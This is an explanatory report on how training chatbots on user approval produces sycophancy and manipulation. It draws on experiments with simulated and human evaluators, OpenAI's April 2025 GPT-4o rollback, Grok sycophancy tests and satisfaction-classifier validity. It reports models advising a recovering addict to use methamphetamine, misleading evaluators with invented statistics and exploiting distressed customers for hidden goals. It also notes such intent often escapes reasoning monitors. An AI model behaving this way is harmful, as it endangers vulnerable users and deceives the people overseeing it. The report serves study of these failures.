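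The researchers also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. They gave it the same simulated user, a man three days off methamphetamine and struggling to stay awake at work, with two different sets of character notes. When the notes described him as heavily reliant on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and told him to take some. When they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it urged him not to relapse. In most harmful cases, the model appealed to the user's own well-being in its reasoning. The researchers used an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and they don't treat it as proof of what caused the replies. But a monitor that checked such reasoning for openly bad intentions would seldom find any.

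### Would real people give such feedback?

The main objection to these experiments is that language models played all the users. A model told to play someone who wants permission to drink may reward permission far more consistently than a real drinker would. Some of the scenarios were also artificial. Real booking tools usually work, and trying something dangerous for the first time doesn't reliably lead to a good experience and a higher rating.

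Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general, but say it only has to be plausible for a small minority, since the model learned to target 2 percent of users. People like agreement and often rate advice before its consequences arrive. Williams and colleagues also point out that users can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf, and that a few may deliberately reward harmful behavior. Repeating the experiment with real people in trouble would have been expensive and ethically questionable.

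This reply deals well with how many gameable users are needed, but less well with how consistent they are. In the simulation, every conversation got a score, and gameable users followed the same instructions each time. Real users rarely rate conversations and often contradict themselves, so a model might need far more conversations to find the same pattern. A large chatbot service does have far more, and Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. It is still unknown how strong and consistent the pattern would have to be for a model to find it.

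The researchers add that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms that optimize for user feedback. This suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the training caused those conversations.

### Real evaluators approve wrong answers

Williams and colleagues also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that studied models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and measured real people's judgments.

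In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

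Wen and colleagues didn't train on these evaluators' decisions. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after training | Share of all judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
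|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one case evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. When it defended a wrong answer, the trained model invented more convincing statistics and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

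The models had never trained on these people's reactions, so the behavior that raised the reward also worked on humans. This is a stronger result than showing that a model exploited only its own reward model.

### A challenge to that evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages to less than a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

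The researchers then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer model, had it write out its reasoning, and included the full passage in the input to both the model and its reward. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. When they removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text explains much of the difference, but the newer model or the written reasoning must also have contributed.

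Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the other version of the question task, retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human evaluators. They found that the training had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They report that the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often can't check everything either.

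Carroll also co-led the research with simulated users, which relied partly on the results he now disputes to answer the objection about simulation. He and his coauthors doubt that the experiment shows how strongly optimizing for human approval encourages a model to mislead in a well-run training system with paid annotators, but they don't dispute that the incentive exists.

The flaw in the reward is a weaker objection when the results are applied to user ratings. People often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, and they rate the reply without checking it, much like a reward model that hasn't seen the passage. The cuts to the model's own copy are harder to defend, since a chatbot in normal use can often give a correct answer. The rerun suggests that a model may learn to earn its reward by being right, when it can, before it learns to mislead. If so, the risk is greatest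 on questions where the model can't find the truth or, as with the failed booking, where people dislike hearing it.

### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, each model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The researchers trained the model to imitate the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what each person had thought of the two messages. The table shows how often a checking model found harmful content before and after training with the second version.

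| Harmful content | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| False claims in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| False claims in posts about news | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

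Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. The simulated customers compared only the two pitches, so they could reward an attractive detail but could not tell that it was invented. El and Zou say that real users might punish such inventions because they can draw on outside knowledge.

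The effect is easy to overstate. El and Zou pair a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14 percent is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. They ran the check for misleading pitches three times, and in two runs the rate was the same before and after training.

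The large rise in false claims in Qwen's posts is more convincing, though Llama's false claims fell. With a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, income and similar facts, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again. False campaign claims did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

El and Zou also tested whether the gain in approval would carry over to real people. Participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the share predicted from the simulated customers. So training on simulated approval can make a model better at pleasing real people, at least when it writes advertisements. The test didn't measure whether people preferred the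 misleading descriptions.

### Which models learn to exploit users

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) follow up more directly on the work on gameable users. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings in which half the simulated users were gameable. They then measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users.

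Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in advice (0.81) and politics (0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The correlation came close to the one in therapy only after they had also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. Larger models seem better both at responding to an explicit reason for caution and at noticing from someone's tone that the person wants approval.

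Safety training accounted for much of the protection in therapy talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. But a model's behavior before training on user feedback was a poor predictor of what it would learn. Three of the models initially showed no difference between the two groups of users, yet one of them ended up exploiting gameable users more than two smaller models did. Most safety tests didn't predict the outcome either. A sycophancy test did in the advice setting, where safer scores went with less exploitation (a correlation of −0.87), but not in the therapy setting.

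The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it earned a very high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what the model already says fairly often. Their simulated users also rewarded some harmless habits, such as asking questions, so models could improve their ratings without exploiting anyone. Because language models again played the users, these results don't establish how real people would respond.

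### What current models do without such training

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, as customer service assistants. They gave each model a hidden business goal that conflicted with its normal recommendation, but did not train it on feedback. They then compared its replies to customers who mentioned a difficulty with its replies to those who said the opposite. One assistant told an airline customer who was short of money that this was a reason to take a $150 voucher, when she could have had a $420 refund.

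Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do it. Among the nine open models, mentioning distress made exploitation 6.7 percentage points more likely, and mentioning money trouble made it 10.4 points more likely. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to be exploited than those who said they knew a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal. Most of these models can therefore already exploit a person's difficulties when something in their instructions favors it, so training on ratings would only have to make them do it more often.

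Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect exploitation from the replies alone. General-purpose models acting as judges averaged at most 62 percent accuracy, against 50 for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79 percent, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability that hadn't appeared in their training. A filter like the one in the booking experiment would face the same difficulty if it relied on a general-purpose judge.

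Ratings may not reveal the problem either. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which people took advice from GPT-4o while it pursued a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated GPT-4o as helpful.

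## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: training and launching on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, tested it on a small number of ChatGPT users, and released it because those users liked it. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw it. The public evidence comes mainly from two OpenAI posts and newspaper interviews with its staff, which disagree on some points.

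### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and published little about it, though Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users soon complained of unearned flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes one person who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much* (2026) reports that when another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to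 live, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Such a change is quick but doesn't alter the trained model itself. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The switch took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

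OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the rollback on April 29. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Its second account, on May 2, described how it had trained, tested and approved the update.

### Several changes at once

The update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data, and memory (what ChatGPT has stored about a user). One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately.

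OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably added to the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company hasn't published what makes up the primary signal or how much weight it gave the thumbs data.

Changes that pass separate tests can still fail in combination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the update, training favored an honest answer over a flattering one by one point. The thumbs reward cuts this lead by 0.4, the memory change by 0.4 and the fresher data by 0.3. The honest answer stays ahead with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and reinforcement learning starts to increase flattery. Separate tests would at most have shown a smaller lead, and only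 if someone had measured it. Removing any one of the three changes would fix the problem, so an engineer who tried only one removal could easily mistake that change for the sole cause.

### What OpenAI found and what it inferred

OpenAI states plainly which rewards it added, which tests it ran and how they turned out, but it is much less definite about causes. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part". It had seen cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

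The Times account is firmer about the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams met on the Monday, reviewed the components of the update and determined that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the article describes no experiment behind that finding, and OpenAI has published none. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, the company would have to train the same update with and without it and measure sycophancy in both versions. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions. Meta published a simpler comparison of this kind, in which it tried three weights for hearts and kept everything else the same.

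The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* includes a statement by Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, about the system prompt that went out with the update. If that prompt encouraged flattery, some of the behavior came from instructions, and Sunday night's change would have removed that part but not the effects of training.

Another difficulty is that the reward OpenAI first added in April can't explain why the previous version was sycophantic too. That version, which OpenAI went back to, was a model from late March known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG.

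User approval could still explain some of it, because OpenAI had been training on approval before April. In its first post, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as one of the ways it already taught its models, so the April reward seems to have added to earlier uses. The Journal reported in December 2025 that researchers had also shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices, which OpenAI called "local user preference optimization".

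Training on approval very probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The experiments on flattering advice and on preference training support this, as do the accounts of people who worked on the model. No one outside OpenAI knows how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed in April, and OpenAI may not know either.

### How OpenAI reviewed the update

The Times report describes how the company chose this version. Engineers had built many candidates with slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave these to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, later known as HH, and those given it were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had introduced systematic usage tracking in early 2023 despite some colleagues'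 doubts. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, also looked good. They covered subjects such as math, coding, personality and general usefulness. A second group of tests could block a launch on safety grounds, but these dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions about topics like suicide or health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of its launch process. The Times notes that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

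The remaining check was to have people talk to each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI's account of what these found differs from the newspaper's. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model slightly off, that some were more concerned about its tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in validating users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

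Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a test result. People may also remember a warning as clearer than it was, and a company has reasons to describe it as vaguer. The difference affects how to judge the decision to launch. If the testers had called the problem sycophancy, OpenAI went ahead despite a specific warning. If they only disliked the tone, OpenAI lacked a test for a problem that nobody had named.

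OpenAI says it considered holding the update back but launched it because of the positive signals from users who had tried it, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

### Why the A/B test was not an independent check

Users liked HH in the A/B test, but training had already rewarded approval, so the result couldn't show whether HH was more helpful or more flattering. Picking the winner from a handful of candidates was a second round of selection for approval, whether users were responding to helpfulness or flattery.

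Daily return visits are also imperfect evidence, even though OpenAI hasn't said that it trained on them. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that flattery can raise them, and the Model Behavior team complained that HH was too eager to prolong conversations, a habit that could raise usage directly.

OpenAI described weighing good evaluations and test results against "only" the subjective impressions of some experts. A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the impressions may have deserved more weight. Suppose half of all updates like this one are real improvements and half mainly flatter, and nine in ten of each kind do well in an A/B test. A good test result then leaves the odds at 50–50. Suppose expert testers also feel uneasy about 60 percent of the flattering updates and 15 percent of the good ones. If they object, the chance that the update mainly flatters rises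 to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80 percent. In this example, the testers' unease is more informative than the A/B test, even though they miss four in ten flattering updates.

The calculation depends on the testers' record. If they disliked every change in tone, their objection to HH would carry no information, and a company that let such complaints stop launches would release very little. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had objected before or how often they were right.

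The public complained about a model that users in the test had liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have had different tastes from those in the test. The vocal users also saw different evidence. Someone who gets a compliment on a business plan may simply enjoy it, but people on X and Reddit saw one another's compliments and began baiting the chatbot with absurd questions. Its praise meant little once they could see that it also praised the idea of a soggy cereal cafe. An A/B test adds up thousands of separate reactions from people who can't make that comparison.

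The test also had no measure of serious harm. At the time, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After replacing GPT-4o as the default model in August, it estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 people in each group would have about 70 such people per group. If a new version doubled that number to 140, the increase would be far too large to be due to chance, but someone would have to count those cases separately to find it, because the average thumbs rating would hardly change. Any of these people who came back every day would have counted in the new version's favor.

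### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, explicitly steer its models away from sycophancy, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. It wrote that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week.

The second post dealt with the launch process. OpenAI said it would:

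- treat problems of behavior, including personality and reliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its other offline tests and A/B experiments;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

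The first of these changes addresses the April decision most directly, because it lets a qualitative warning stop a launch. But OpenAI set no threshold, so people under pressure to release still have to decide when a warning is serious enough. Volunteers could look for faults and compare notes, as the public did, but they are less likely than the public to include someone in a crisis who has found a chatbot that agrees with them.

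Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction probably would not have caught the problem, since HH also did better on daily return visits. Experts told Fortune (2025) just after the rollback that targeted interventions might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would require companies to substantially change how they develop and train models.

### After the rollback

OpenAI kept GG partly because its engineers didn't want to lose its gains in math, science and coding. GPT-4o therefore remained the default model, and sycophantic, into the summer. The Times reporters learned of almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine were admitted to a hospital. These cases don't establish how often such crises happen or whether sycophancy caused them, but some of the conversations followed the pattern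 that had worried OpenAI's staff. ChatGPT told one man that he lived in a simulated reality, and another that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet.

A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave further reason to be careful about measuring success by usage. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not be the cause, since lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more. But if a company treats frequent use as a sign of success, it will wrongly include some people who are doing badly.

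GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss a harmful pattern that built up over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year.

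In early December, Altman went further and declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that his memo told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They took this to mean signals such as one-click feedback rather than professionals' evaluations of answers. They wrote that an earlier shift toward such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but had also greatly raised the number of daily users on OpenAI's internal dashboards. Altman now believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this feedback and could get the benefits.

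The memo doesn't necessarily conflict with the promises OpenAI made in May. "Better use" could mean filtering ratings, giving them less weight where flattery is likely, or checking the result with the new sycophancy tests. It could also mean using more ratings. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to tell which.

Users came back more often to HH, which OpenAI withdrew, so return visits don't always show that a model is useful. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong repeated to the Times the company's view that people return because ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". For many uses this is a fair inference, since people stop using a tool that wastes their time.

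### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI meant to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days Altman restored the old model for paying customers. "ok, we hear you all on 4o," he wrote on Reddit (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). In a public question session that October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman answered that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want".

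On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) justified the removal by saying that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Journal reported a further reason, citing people briefed on the decision: company officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

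The 0.1 percent figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 had access, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the figure represents about 100,000 people, while the Journal says it could be hundreds of thousands.

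Many of those who remained were deeply attached to the model. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and some users tried to build copies of the model at home. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust".

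This approval is better evidence of benefit than a quick thumbs-up. Many of these people had used GPT-4o for months, knew the criticisms and still believed it had helped them, which is close to the standard of benefit on reflection. Some of them are probably right. However, people led into a false belief by a chatbot may also keep approving of it for months, as some Claude users did, so lasting approval doesn't show who benefited. The people harmed most may also be unable to speak up.

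Counts of harm are also hard to interpret. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says that most involve GPT-4o. But a version of GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for more than a year, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models. It would help to compare the rate of serious harm per user for GPT-4o and its successors, among similar people, but nobody has published that comparison.

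OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's defenders "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users who dislike praise can use these controls to reduce it, and those most drawn to praise can get more. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o stayed available to developers after it left ChatGPT, and GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026.

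By February 2026, a California judge had agreed to combine 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. In June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, as Stan reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). New York's attorney general subpoenaed documents on how the company maintains engagement and on its models' sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

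Eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states' main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency. The Times reporting supports part of this, since OpenAI favored a version that brought people back more often. It doesn't show that anyone set out to make the model flatter people, and the staff who noticed the flattery objected to it. If investigators obtain internal training records, those could show how the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected the model.

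### Grok 4.1: preferred by users, more sycophantic on a test

OpenAI never published sycophancy scores for HH alongside its A/B results. In November 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, published both for one model on the same day.

For two weeks before the launch, xAI quietly gave early builds of the model to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78 percent of the time. xAI had trained the new model to improve its style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, using other AI models to judge its answers.

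xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. One user, for instance, asks for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate and guesses nitrogen. The earlier Grok 4 had a sycophancy rate of 7 percent. Grok 4.1 had a rate of 19 percent when it reasoned before answering and 23 percent when it didn't. The card also states that training the model to be less sycophantic had reduced its sycophancy. That may be true in comparison with the same model before this training, but the rate was still roughly three times Grok 4's.

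So users preferred the new model even though it did worse on sycophancy. The two documents don't show that they preferred it because it agreed with them. The launch post doesn't name the previous model, which may not have been Grok 4. It also reports that the new model makes fewer factual errors and is better at creative writing. People choosing between replies may care more about tone than about deference on facts, which is what the sycophancy test measures.

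One of xAI's own examples shows how tone can turn into unfounded reassurance. A user writes only that they miss their cat so much it hurts. Grok 4.1 assumes the cat has died, as the older model did, and adds that the user gave it a good life "and they knew it". Nothing in the message supports this reassurance, but it is kind, and many people would prefer a reply that included it.

For the next version, Grok 4.20, xAI had a language model judge how serious undesirable behavior was during training, and lowered the reward accordingly. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the results. In the table, the paired figures for Grok 4.1 are with and without reasoning, and those for Grok 4.20 are with one agent and with several.

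| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer after a wrong suggestion | 7% | 19%, 23% | 4%, 3% |
| Gives substantially different replies to users with opposite beliefs | 36% | not reported | 35%, 38% |
| Validates a user's persistent delusion | 4% | 8% | 2% |

On the first and third tests, Grok 4.20 did better than both earlier models, and xAI links the fall in validated delusions to its training against sycophancy. The second test starts from a real conversation, such as a question about UFO sightings, and adds that the user does or doesn't believe in aliens. Grok 4.20 adapted its replies to the user's beliefs about as often as Grok 4 did, even though it had stopped accepting wrong answers to factual questions. The card gives no figures on users' preferences, so it is unclear whether Grok 4.20 lost any approval by correcting people more often.

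## Checking whether the classifier still measures satisfaction

After a developer has trained a model against a satisfaction classifier, the classifier may still predict thumbs or hearts well even though those reactions have become a weaker sign of satisfaction. It then keeps its predictive validity but loses construct validity. Meta's work with hearts is the best public test of this, because Han and colleagues published the classifier's scores, the live reactions and a separate measure of helpfulness for the same models.

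### What survived at Meta

Before training on hearts, the researchers ran a backtest on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the classifier scored the answers. The researchers then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts during its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, so the score accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in those changes. With only ten versions, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99.

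From this result, Han and colleagues concluded that they could predict whether "an arbitrary new LLM" would improve or worsen users' experience, as measured by hearts. But Meta hadn't directly optimized any of the ten versions for hearts, so the backtest shows only that the classifier could rank models trained without that optimization.

The versions trained on hearts were a harder test of the classifier. Its average score rose by 18 percent with the smaller weight on hearts and by 33 percent with the larger one, while hearts in the live test rose by 9.7 and 28 percent, respectively. The classifier correctly predicted that hearts would rise in both versions, and that they would rise more with the larger weight. The sizes of the increases are difficult to compare, because hearts were about a hundred times as common in the classifier's training data as in real use, and its scores aren't literal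 forecasts. Meta also left the numbers off its published plot of the backtest, so outsiders can't check whether the trained versions fit the earlier pattern. The classifier kept at least some of its predictive validity, but two trained versions are too few to say more.

The evidence for construct validity was weaker. As hearts rose, helpfulness scores fell, and the chatbot said goodbye to people who had just greeted it. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, so they are also only a proxy for benefit. People who used the chatbot for role-play or company may also have had good reasons to like the new version. Still, Meta could no longer treat a rise in hearts as evidence that replies had improved in general. Han and colleagues advise using the classifier to approve releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because relying on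 it alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

### Three ways a classifier is exposed

How far a developer can trust a classifier's score for a new model depends on the part the classifier played in producing that model.

A classifier is most at risk of no longer measuring satisfaction when it is used as the reward. Meta's training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, and the chatbot wrote four replies per prompt. Depending on how Meta counted examples, its reward models scored between one and five million replies. A fault that affects one reply in ten thousand would have come up at least a hundred times, and training could have reinforced it each time. After training, a high score from this classifier mostly shows that the chatbot learned to get high scores.

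A developer can instead keep the classifier out of training and use it only to choose between finished versions. The classifier's errors then matter only to the extent that they differ between candidates. The backtest is good evidence for this use as long as the candidates resemble the ten old models. A candidate no longer resembles those models if the developer has trained it on approval in some other way, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 launch.

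The easiest exposure to overlook is that of a second classifier that is not used for training or selection but learned from the same kind of labels as the reward. Two classifiers trained on separate halves of Meta's data would probably both have learned that messages saying goodbye tend to get hearts. Training a model to score higher on one would then raise its score on the other too, and the developer might mistake this for independent confirmation.

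The problem is worse when the classifiers' errors are more closely correlated. In the earlier example of regressional failure, a reply that scored 3 points above average was only 2 points better. A second classifier with equally large but uncorrelated errors would, on average, give that reply the correct score of 2 points above average. If the two classifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second classifier's score would average 2.8, which would appear to confirm nearly the whole gain.

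A difference in training data helped Nie and colleagues with version 12 of Meta's character chatbot, when the reward models trained on public conversations disagreed sharply with those trained on internal ones. Models trained on the same conversations might well have agreed.

### Why old error rates mislead

Even a classifier that makes many mistakes can give a good estimate of how many users are satisfied, provided the developer knows how often it is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of satisfied users that it labels satisfied, and specificity is the share of dissatisfied users that it labels dissatisfied. If a share θ of users is truly satisfied, the classifier reports

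θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses.

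The correction works only with the right error rates. In this invented example, a developer measures the error rates before training a model against the classifier, and the rates change during training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Users truly satisfied | 60% | 55% |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Share the classifier reports as satisfied | 55% | 65% |
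| Estimate using the old error rates | 60% | 74% |
| Estimate using fresh error rates | 60% | 55% |

Before training, 400 out of 1,000 users were dissatisfied, and the classifier mislabeled 40 of them as satisfied. After training, 450 were dissatisfied, and it mislabeled about 158 of them. This could happen if the new model is so friendly that users thank it even when it hasn't solved their problem.

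The reported share rises by ten points while true satisfaction falls by five. Correcting the reported figure with the old error rates moves it further from the truth, because the formula divides the rise by the old J of 0.75 and turns ten points into nearly fourteen.

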